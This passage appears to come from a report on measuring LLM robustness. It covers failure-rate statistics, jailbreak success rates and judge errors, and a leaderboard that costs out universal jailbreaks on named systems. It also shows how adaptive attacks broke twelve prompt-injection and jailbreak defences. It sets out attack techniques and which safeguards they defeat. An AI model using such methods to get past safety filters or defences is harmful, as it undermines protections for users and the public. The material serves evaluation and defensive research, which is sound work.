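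The number of inputs tested matters, not the number of hours. If a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test the equivalent of ten billion hours of operation in 16 days. A popular chatbot needs far more tests because it receives far more inputs. To show with 95% confidence that it will average no more than one failure over its next N messages, testers need about 3N probes without a failure. If it handles ten million messages a day and the publisher will accept one spoiler a year, they need about 11 billion probes.

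According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), it takes about three billion failure-free runs to show that a program fails at most once in a billion, but testers can leave out any inputs on which they have proved the program safe. If the proof covers 99% of expected use, 30 million failure-free runs on the remaining 1% are enough. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model's refusals, so chatbot testers can't yet use this method.

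The other way to support a stronger claim is to begin with good reasons for confidence. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who has no such reasons and gives every possible failure rate the same weight. After any period without a failure, this observer should think there is a 50% chance that the system will run for the same period again without one. Similarly, if every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first (a uniform prior), 520 clean probes give a 50% chance that the next 520 will also be clean.

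They then worked out how confident an observer would need to be at the start to reach a strong conclusion. In their example, the system should have an even chance of running for a million hours, but the engineers can test it for only 1,000. They tried starting opinions that would lead an observer to conclude, after a clean test, that the system met this target. In one, the observer had already given the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and in another 49.9%, so the test contributed almost nothing in either case.

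Littlewood and Strigini considered what might justify that initial confidence. One source is the developer's track record. But an observer who began with no opinion and has seen ten products in a row meet their targets should still expect a one-in-twelve chance that the next will miss. Another is redundancy, such as two programs that check each other. Experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the combination is less reliable than it would be if they failed independently. For the same reason, a publisher with two spoiler filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 can't assume that together they miss only one in a million. Mathematical proofs also help, but they apply to a formal description of the program, which may not match the program in use. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining these kinds of evidence supports somewhat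 stronger claims, though nowhere near one failure in a billion hours.

Several standard priors are meant to express no opinion about the failure rate, but they disagree most when testers have seen no failures. After 520 clean probes, the uniform prior gives an average failure rate of 0.19%, and the Jeffreys prior gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using whatever real information is available, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them in later calculations.

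Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, take an intermediate approach. The assessor states only how likely the failure rate is to fall within each of a few broad ranges, then assumes the worst case consistent with those probabilities. Suppose the assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a full uniform prior, this takes 4,602 tasks without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges, it takes about 39,000 to 47,000. The first figure is lower mostly because it depends on details of the prior that the assessor might be unable to defend.

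A developer who wants to claim a very low failure rate for a language model faces the same difficulty, and the record of earlier models doesn't help. In the contest that CAISI analysed, attackers hijacked agents running on all 13 models. Those attackers could adapt, so their success doesn't show how often random probes would make a model fail, but it does mean a developer needs a specific reason to start out very confident in a new model.

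Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after about twenty years and found that their basic argument still held. They added that they had never meant to set one numerical limit for every system, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was now whether the testing equipment and the judge were reliable. Judge reliability is a serious problem for language models, because their judges often disagree. If a judge wrongly reported a spoiler only once in 10,000 replies, three billion probes of a perfect chatbot would still produce 300,000 false alarms, and people would have to check them all before concluding that no attack had succeeded.

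## Success rates, repeated attempts and the cost of a break

When some attacks succeed, testers usually report an attack success rate, such as 12% of goals. This rate depends on the model, but also on which goals the testers chose, how they attacked, how many attempts they made and how the judge scored the replies. Changing any of these can change the rate a great deal, even if the model stays the same.

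Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open models, using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. Three judges scored the replies. One method translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu. For this method, a judge that looks only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A trained classifier counted 94, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were counted four, or 2.7%. The method ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, which involves no refusal but is no use to an attacker.

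The number of attempts also changed the ranking. On a model called Vicuna, a method that keeps rewording the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. But the rewording method could draw up to 25 replies per request, and the story method only one. When each could draw at most five, the story method won by 50 points. (The researchers had also cut the rewording method from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.)

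They then sent the 50 requests without a jailbreak. When they sent each request once, Llama 2 complied with none, according to all three judges. When they sent each one 100 times, the success rate was 100% according to the refusal-phrase judge and 50% according to the language-model judge. Some replies were incoherent or off topic, which helps to explain the gap between the judges.

### When two rates can be compared

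In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a measured success rate as an estimate of the chance that an attack achieves a goal drawn from a stated population under stated conditions. They consider a comparison of two rates meaningful when both it makes sense to compare the underlying chances (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a good estimate of its own underlying chance (measurement validity).

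To define that chance, testers need what the paper calls a probabilistic threat model. It consists of exact criteria for success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's knowledge and budget. Testers also need a rule for combining many attempts at a goal into one verdict.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods measured their success rates in different ways. It reported 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers sampled 392 replies to each request and judged only the most promising one. For GCG, they generated and judged a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures don't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug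 with three-year survival on an old one.

Repeating a request unchanged is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 50 times, with the randomness of its replies increased. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% in about 50 attempts, although the judges in the two studies were not identical. Anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and counts the best of many attempts should therefore first show that it works better than repeating the original request.

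The same 160 requests also illustrate a failure of validity. The earlier study treated all of them as harmful, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Attacks on a model that answers such questions will have a high success rate even though the model has done nothing unsafe.

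### How the judge's mistakes move a rate

Suppose a fraction r of attacks really succeed. The judge detects a share t of these successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failed attacks as successes. The rate that testers should expect to measure is then

tr + f(1 − r).

Suppose two chatbots each give in to half of all attacks. For the first, the judge detects 76% of the successful attacks and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it detects 90% and miscounts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second chatbot looks much less safe, though both are equally safe. The judge classifies 80% of the replies correctly in both cases, so a single accuracy figure would not reveal the difference in its errors. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

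Testers who know t and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

r = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

This works only if the judge's error rates in the test match those the testers measured in the sample. A recent benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, shows that the two can differ greatly.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, to eight systems whose weights anyone can download. They sent each request as written and again after transforming it with known jailbreaks, and the same judge scored both sets of replies. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The researchers call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap. It separates the effect of the attacks from the systems' tendency to give unsafe replies anyway, and the two can differ widely. For example, requests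 about violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe replies without an attack, 1.56%, but the rate rose to 16.67% with one.

The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems, which leaves an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without one. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, they may have failed to understand the transformed requests, or the judge may have failed to decode their replies. Only the first explanation would mean that the systems were robust, and Maple and colleagues could not tell which was right.

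Measured against human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, a system that never gave an unsafe reply would still have a measured rate of 37.9%, twice the average found under attack. Solving for the true rate gives a negative number, so these error rates cannot be used to correct the results. The judge must have flagged safe replies far less often in the benchmark than in the labelled sample, which came from only 15 requests and was mostly labelled by one person alone.

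The gap of 7.57 points is uncertain for the same reason. If the judge wrongly flags more of the odd replies that jailbreaks produce, part of the gap comes from the judge's errors. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-reply rates as precise, but think the judge is consistent enough to grade systems against a common reference. This requires the judge to make similar errors on every system, and they acknowledge that it may not. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so the fall to 7.57 is not evidence that models became safer.

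### A hundred tries at the same goal

If each try at goal i succeeds with a fixed chance pᵢ, independently of the others, the expected share of goals that fall within k tries is the average over all goals of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

Suppose the publisher's testers ask the detective-novel chatbot for the endings of 100 novels, once each, and it reveals one, a success rate of 1%. If every novel has a 1% chance of being spoiled on each try, an attacker who makes 100 tries at each will get about 63 of the endings. But if the chatbot always reveals the ending of one particular novel and never any other, the attacker will get only that ending, however many tries they make. A single try at each novel cannot distinguish these cases, but repeated tries can, because in the second case the chatbot will reveal the same ending every time.

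How the chance of success varies across goals therefore matters as much as the average. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of Llama 2's replies, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose steadily. The added randomness had moved many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, which matters far more over 49 tries than in one.

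Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* compares a method that randomly alters letters in the request with one that uses a specially trained model to write attacks. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the random alterations did worse on the first try but overtook the trained model by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 92.6% of goals, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

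False alarms accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, independently each time, it will report at least one success within 100 tries for 63% of the goals for which every reply was safe.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Testers can rarely make as many attempts as attackers might, so they extrapolate. The obvious method, which puts each goal's observed success rate into the formula above as its chance per attempt, treats any goal that testers failed to achieve in 100 attempts as impossible. If a goal has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the chance that every attempt fails is 61% over 100 attempts and less than 1% over 1,000.

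The best-of-N paper instead assumes that the goals' chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, a and b. It fits the curve to the number of successes on each goal. If U(n) is the share of goals still unbroken after n tries, then for large numbers of tries

U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)ᵃ.

For example, if 40% of goals are unbroken after 100 tries and a is 0.4, about 16% will still be unbroken after 1,000. When a is small, many goals have a near-zero chance of being broken on each try, so they will stay unbroken for many tries.

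The researchers tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Their worst prediction was about 6 points too low. This is good accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation, though several of the attacks already had success rates close to 100%, which left little room for the predictions to be wrong.

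The method has two weaknesses for testing strong systems. First, a Beta distribution gives no goal a success probability of exactly zero, so the model implies that an attacker will eventually achieve every goal, even if the system makes some of them impossible. Second, if no attempt has succeeded so far, the best-fitting curve predicts that none ever will, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk of later failures.

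Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why another common method, fitting a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic axes, often misleads. The rates after 10 and 20 tries come from the same samples, so their errors are related, which ordinary line-fitting ignores. The early part of the curve may also reflect the easy goals, while the later part depends on the hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues too fit a Beta distribution to the counts, and they use more of the tries on goals that have not yet been achieved. When checked against 10,000 samples per problem, their predictions were at least as good as the older methods' in every case they tried. Their method assumes that each goal's chance of success stays fixed, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from earlier replies.

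### Near misses as evidence

A system may also face many different questions, each asked only once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst of them will be. For each test question they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A developer can often calculate this directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, including text it did not produce. A test can therefore measure how likely the unwanted behaviour was even if it never occurred.

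The method converts each question's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and uses the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives reasons to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Extending that line predicts the score of the worst question in a much larger set. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln p for the worst question by the same factor.

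For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions gets a spoiler from the chatbot once in 10⁶ replies, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 questions will get a spoiler about once in 460 replies, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The testers might make this forecast without having seen a spoiler.

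When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

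Most of these tests concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time. In all the tests, the later questions came from the same source as the earlier ones, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who change their approach, only a larger number of the same kind of attack.

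*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, tested two strategies on small models for estimating very small probabilities with less computation. Importance sampling means choosing inputs that make the rare output more likely and then correcting for that choice. Extrapolation means estimating the probability from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. On one of the models, the two versions of importance sampling had average errors of 2.2 and 3.3 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.8 for the better version of extrapolation and 6.5 for a constant guess.

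*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the replies instead of the inputs. For some questions, a harmful reply appears only after 10,000 samples or more. The researchers therefore sample from a second, deliberately unsafe model and weight each harmful reply to correct for the difference. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely as a publisher's chatbot to produce a particular spoiler, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a spoiler. The estimate will be too low if the chatbot fails in ways that the unsafe model does not.

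Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They sample replies from it and periodically shift their effort towards unfinished ones that seem to be heading for a failure. All these methods estimate how often a model fails on given questions, or on questions from a given source, but not which questions a determined attacker would find.

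### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

The outside evaluator FAR.AI studied how much it costs an attacker to find an attack that works reliably. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading systems in June and July 2026: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The tests covered chemical, biological, explosive and cyber threats, with radiological and nuclear threats combined as a fifth domain.

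They began with 67 building blocks, adapted mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. These were 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 ways to transform the text or turn it into another medium, and six follow-up messages. Even with limits on which blocks could be combined, they produced more than 10⁸ different jailbreaks, which the report calls variants.

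Nobody could test them all, so the team drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. One experienced red-teamer also put together 500 by hand, with the same even spread but a free choice of everything else. For each domain there were 72 harmful requests, half of them technical and half plainly malicious. Each variant had to pass three stages, separately for each system and domain:

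1. It had to succeed on at least four of eight requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 new ones.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72.

Variants that passed the last stage counted as universal jailbreaks. The early stages saved money by discarding weak candidates. A variant that succeeds on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, compared with 11% for one that succeeds on 25%.

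| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Of the random variants, 6.3% were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert variants. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. A success rate for random variants therefore greatly understates what an experienced person can do with the same building blocks. The expert's advantage seems to have come from choosing effective blocks, since the expert variants did best in the same domains as the random ones.

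The tests measured whole systems, including their filters. When the team sent Fable 5 the harmful requests with no jailbreak, its filters blocked every one before the model could generate a reply, so this result shows little about how the model would behave without the filters.

The judge combined three automated scorers that all had to agree. On 600 replies that people had labelled, it counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would have a measured success rate of about 76%, barely above the 75% needed to qualify. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would usually have scored below the threshold. Ten jailbreaks did reach the threshold in biology on an older system, Grok 4.3, so the judge can't have missed that many in every case. Missed successes may still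 partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four systems.

Missed jailbreaks are a less likely explanation for the clean results of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Human reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen replies from two earlier models by the same developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks after a second review.

### The price of a jailbreak

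The cost of finding a jailbreak has an advantage over a success rate because it accounts for the attacker's budget, so people can compare it with what a real attacker could afford. But the cost depends on how the attacker is assumed to search and on what counts as a jailbreak.

The figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculated the expected cost for an attacker who needs only one and stops when it turns up. It is roughly

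price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 attempts. If a share s of candidates survives the first eight, the average is 8 + 95s attempts per candidate. The attacker needs 103 attempts to have an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, while keeping the chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time to at most 5%. The researchers raise the cost of a break if the successful jailbreaks are close copies, because ten versions of one trick are harder to come across than ten unrelated tricks.

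The estimated cost of a break depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For cyber threats on Grok 4.5, the simple average was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The attacker who screens candidates would pay $206, and one who makes all 103 attempts on every candidate would pay $954. Cyber was the cheapest of Grok 4.5's domains by the simple average, but for the attacker who screens, it was the most expensive of the four in which the search had found anything. The ranking of the systems was more stable than the dollar amounts and stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

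In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one of the domains tested. The announcement also overstates this result by presenting $58 as enough for an attack that works in all of them.

None of these prices includes the labour of building FAR.AI's tools or the risk that a company will notice thousands of harmful requests and close the account. If a jailbreak becomes public, though, only the first attacker has to pay to find it. The researchers didn't check whether the harmful replies were accurate, so the prices don't show what usable help would cost.

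### What a cost of "more than $14,200" means

When the random search found nothing, Timm and colleagues reported a lower bound on the cost instead. None of the 1,000 random variants worked, so by the rule of three, the share that work is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. An attacker searching at random would then have to try at least 333 candidates on average, at an estimated cost of $14,200.

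This is a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of variants work, the chance of finding one among the first 100 is 26%. The $14,200 figure is also doubtful. Under the report's formula, rejecting a hopeless candidate after eight attempts should cost about a thirteenth as much as rejecting it after 103, yet the published bound is the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates first. An attacker who screens them might therefore spend far less.

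If the 1,000 variants were a simple random sample, finding no universal jailbreak among them would still be compatible with 0.3% of the pool working, which is about 300,000 of its more than 10⁸ variants. But the sample was spread evenly over the core strategies, with about 43 variants for each. For any one strategy, finding no successes in 43 tries is compatible with nearly 7% of its variants working.

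The expert's 500 failures are a better reason to doubt that so many working variants exist. An expert variant was about 12 times as likely to work as a random one on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the expert had a similar advantage against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.3% of the pool worked, roughly 18 to 39 of the expert variants should have succeeded, but none did. However, the advantage may be smaller against systems already trained to resist the tricks that experts favour.

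Both searches used only attacks fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target's replies, because running them on so many variants and requests would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. An attacker who adapts might therefore pay less than $14,200 to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

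## Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance, as testers do in most published tests of language models. A fixed test set is a list of probes that testers write before the test and do not change in response to the system. With such a list, testers need few resources, can put the same questions to every model, and can quickly see whether an old weakness has returned. But a real attacker can try something else when the model refuses.

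Suppose the publisher collects 200 questions in which someone got a spoiler by claiming to be a book's proofreader. The staff install a filter that blocks any message containing the word "proofreader", send the 200 questions again, and get no spoilers. A fan who runs into the filter then claims to be the typesetter and gets a spoiler. Another 2,000 questions from people claiming to be proofreaders would not have revealed this weakness, because the staff had designed the filter to block that claim. The fan found it by changing the attack after learning something about the filter.

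Cryptographers have long assumed that the opponent knows a great deal. In the 19th century, Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". The principle is practical because a leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design. Some testers of AI systems now make the same assumption. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker the defence's prompts and decision rules but not its weights.

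In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence or the system's replies. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker must begin after the developers have completely specified the defence. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack on the new version.

### Image defences that seemed to work

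Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which shows how the network's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference whose developers claimed that they withstood attackers with full access to the network. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a rounding step. Attacks that followed the gradient then failed, even though altered images could still cause the network to make errors. The researchers estimated a usable gradient and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

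One of these defences recoded the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. The network still classified 50% of the altered images correctly under its developers' own attack, but none under the new attack. The developers had also combined the recoding with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks generated against it during training, and had reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieved without the recoding, because the network had learned to resist only a weak attack.

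Both defences that did not hide the gradient used adversarial training, and their developers' claims held up. The claims were modest, since even the better of the two networks misclassified about half of the altered images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it works poorly for large models and does not carry over to other threat models.

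By 2020, nearly all developers of new image defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 defences they took from leading conferences, although almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one. The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the developers' own. Most of the 13 defences added no robustness, so a developer's claim to have tested adaptively means little unless the attack suits the defence.

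No single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automates part of the process with a program that searches for a combination of known techniques to suit each defence, though people devised the techniques themselves. On 24 defences, the program did at least about as well as the standard collection of attacks, and on ten of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples.

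### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues described a similar exercise on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero after testing with either fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose attacks not tailored to the defence.

In all the new attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposed candidates, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best ones to write the next batch. The researchers used four families of attack. The first followed gradients, the second trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and the third (the search attack) had a language model revise the best earlier attempts. In the fourth, people wrote the attacks in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they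 thought most likely to work.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more on three, 71% on PIGuard |
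| A secret the attacker should not know | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case on Data Sentinel, 95% on MELON |

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attacker that adapts to the system also adapts to the judge. At one point, the trained attacker had learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, which did not test the defence.

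Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, are the two defences mentioned earlier whose attack success rates rose from about 1% to above 95%. The 1% figure depended heavily on the underlying model. Spotlighting achieved it on a model already trained by its developers to resist prompt injection, where only 5% of the fixed attacks succeeded with no added defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made little difference even against the fixed attacks, which succeeded 28% of the time with it and 30% without it.

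The fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. A developer who tested a defence on this model with only the fixed attacks would have got a perfect score whether or not the defence worked.

The search attack succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, in 47% of cases. This fits poorly with the paper's statement that defences of this kind add no robustness. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break the defences on this model, but they ran the search only once per scenario and found that its results varied a lot between runs.

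Knowing about the defence helped the attacker. MELON runs an agent a second time with a hidden, harmless request and checks whether the agent takes the same actions. On one model, the search attack beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know it was there, and in 95% when the attacker had full details of its design. Participants in the human contest didn't know whether a defence was in place, but they still beat every challenge.

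People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours people because it combines the results of up to several hundred of them and compares those with one run of a program. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

The contest ran each task with and without the defence. Whether anyone succeeded at all is a more useful measure of the defence's effect here than the share of submissions that succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it, but it seems unlikely that the filter helped the attackers. The prizes rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions, and the share of successful submissions partly reflects how many people did this.

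Some newer defences enforce rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn that developers have again tested these defences mostly on fixed attacks. In a small experiment, one of them, Progent, reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker who can adapt can also use the fixed attacks, so the lower figure shows that this adaptive attack was weak, and a stronger one might still do better against Progent.

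*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) provides better evidence that a defence can survive adaptation. It reran its whole attack procedure against the finished version of a guard for AI agents. The guard reduced the success rate of attacks on private data from 43.3% to 8.3%, but reduced that of attacks on the agent's specifications only from 53.3% to 43.3%. The attacker had just three rounds of revision in each case, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

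### What a failed campaign proves

A campaign is one complete run of an adaptive attack from a fresh start. Kaur counts each campaign as a single trial, even if it contains 100 linked probes. After 100 independent probes without a success, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. After one failed campaign, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is also 95%, which rules out very little. Five failed campaigns lower the bound to 45%, and it takes 59 to reach 5%. Each campaign needs a different person or random seed, and nobody may use what they learned from an earlier campaign.

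These bounds leave out how good the attacker is. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure succeeds on an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds on an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

This is the earlier formula for random probes, with the procedure's success rates in place of the model's failure rates. Kaur expresses the result in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe:

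bits = n × log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)].

Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An acceptable model is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to survive a campaign, so surviving divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. This is 3.17 bits of evidence, enough to reduce a 50% chance that the model is unsafe to 10%. If random probes succeeded 0.1% of the time against unsafe models and 0.05% of the time against acceptable ones, a tester would need about 4,400 independent probes without a success to get as much evidence.

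Suppose another team also breaks 90% of unsafe models, but breaks 85% of acceptable ones too. Each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 0.10/0.15, or two-thirds. Five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than the more discriminating team provides with one. If a team broke both kinds of model equally often, its failure would provide no evidence. The attack success rate on unsafe models is 90% in every case, so that rate alone does not show how much evidence a failed campaign provides.

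Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and the arithmetic for repeated campaigns holds only if the campaigns' results are independent. Suppose the first team always breaks nine in ten unsafe models and one in ten acceptable models, and never breaks the rest. After one failure, every further campaign by that team against the same model will also fail, whether the model is unsafe or acceptable. Five failures therefore divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, not by 9⁵, or 59,049. Something like this happened with the image defences. Running the same gradient attack five times against a network that hid its gradient would have produced five failures but no more evidence than one. Testers in this position would learn more from a different method of attack.

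### Trying the attack on a system known to be breakable

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know to be breakable. Medical laboratories similarly test a sample known to contain the virus before they trust a negative result. The publisher could train a copy of its chatbot to reveal the murderer under some condition, hide the condition from the red team, and count how many campaigns find it.

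If nine out of ten campaigns succeed, the best estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the 95% lower bound is only 0.61. With q₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign against the real chatbot would provide 3.17 bits if q₁ is at the best estimate and 1.2 bits if it is at the lower bound. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind, but almost none report how often their attacks succeed on them.

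In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) built positive controls for 13 image defences. They replaced the final stage of each network with one that was certain to misclassify at least one image within the allowed range of changes, then ran the developers' original attack on the altered network. A sound attack should find such an error almost every time, so they set the pass mark at 95%. The attacks failed for 11 of the 13 defences.

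One attack found the planted errors only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the code, which let part of the network change during the attack. After they fixed the mistake and gave the attack more steps, it found every planted error. Against the original defence, the corrected attack reduced accuracy from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

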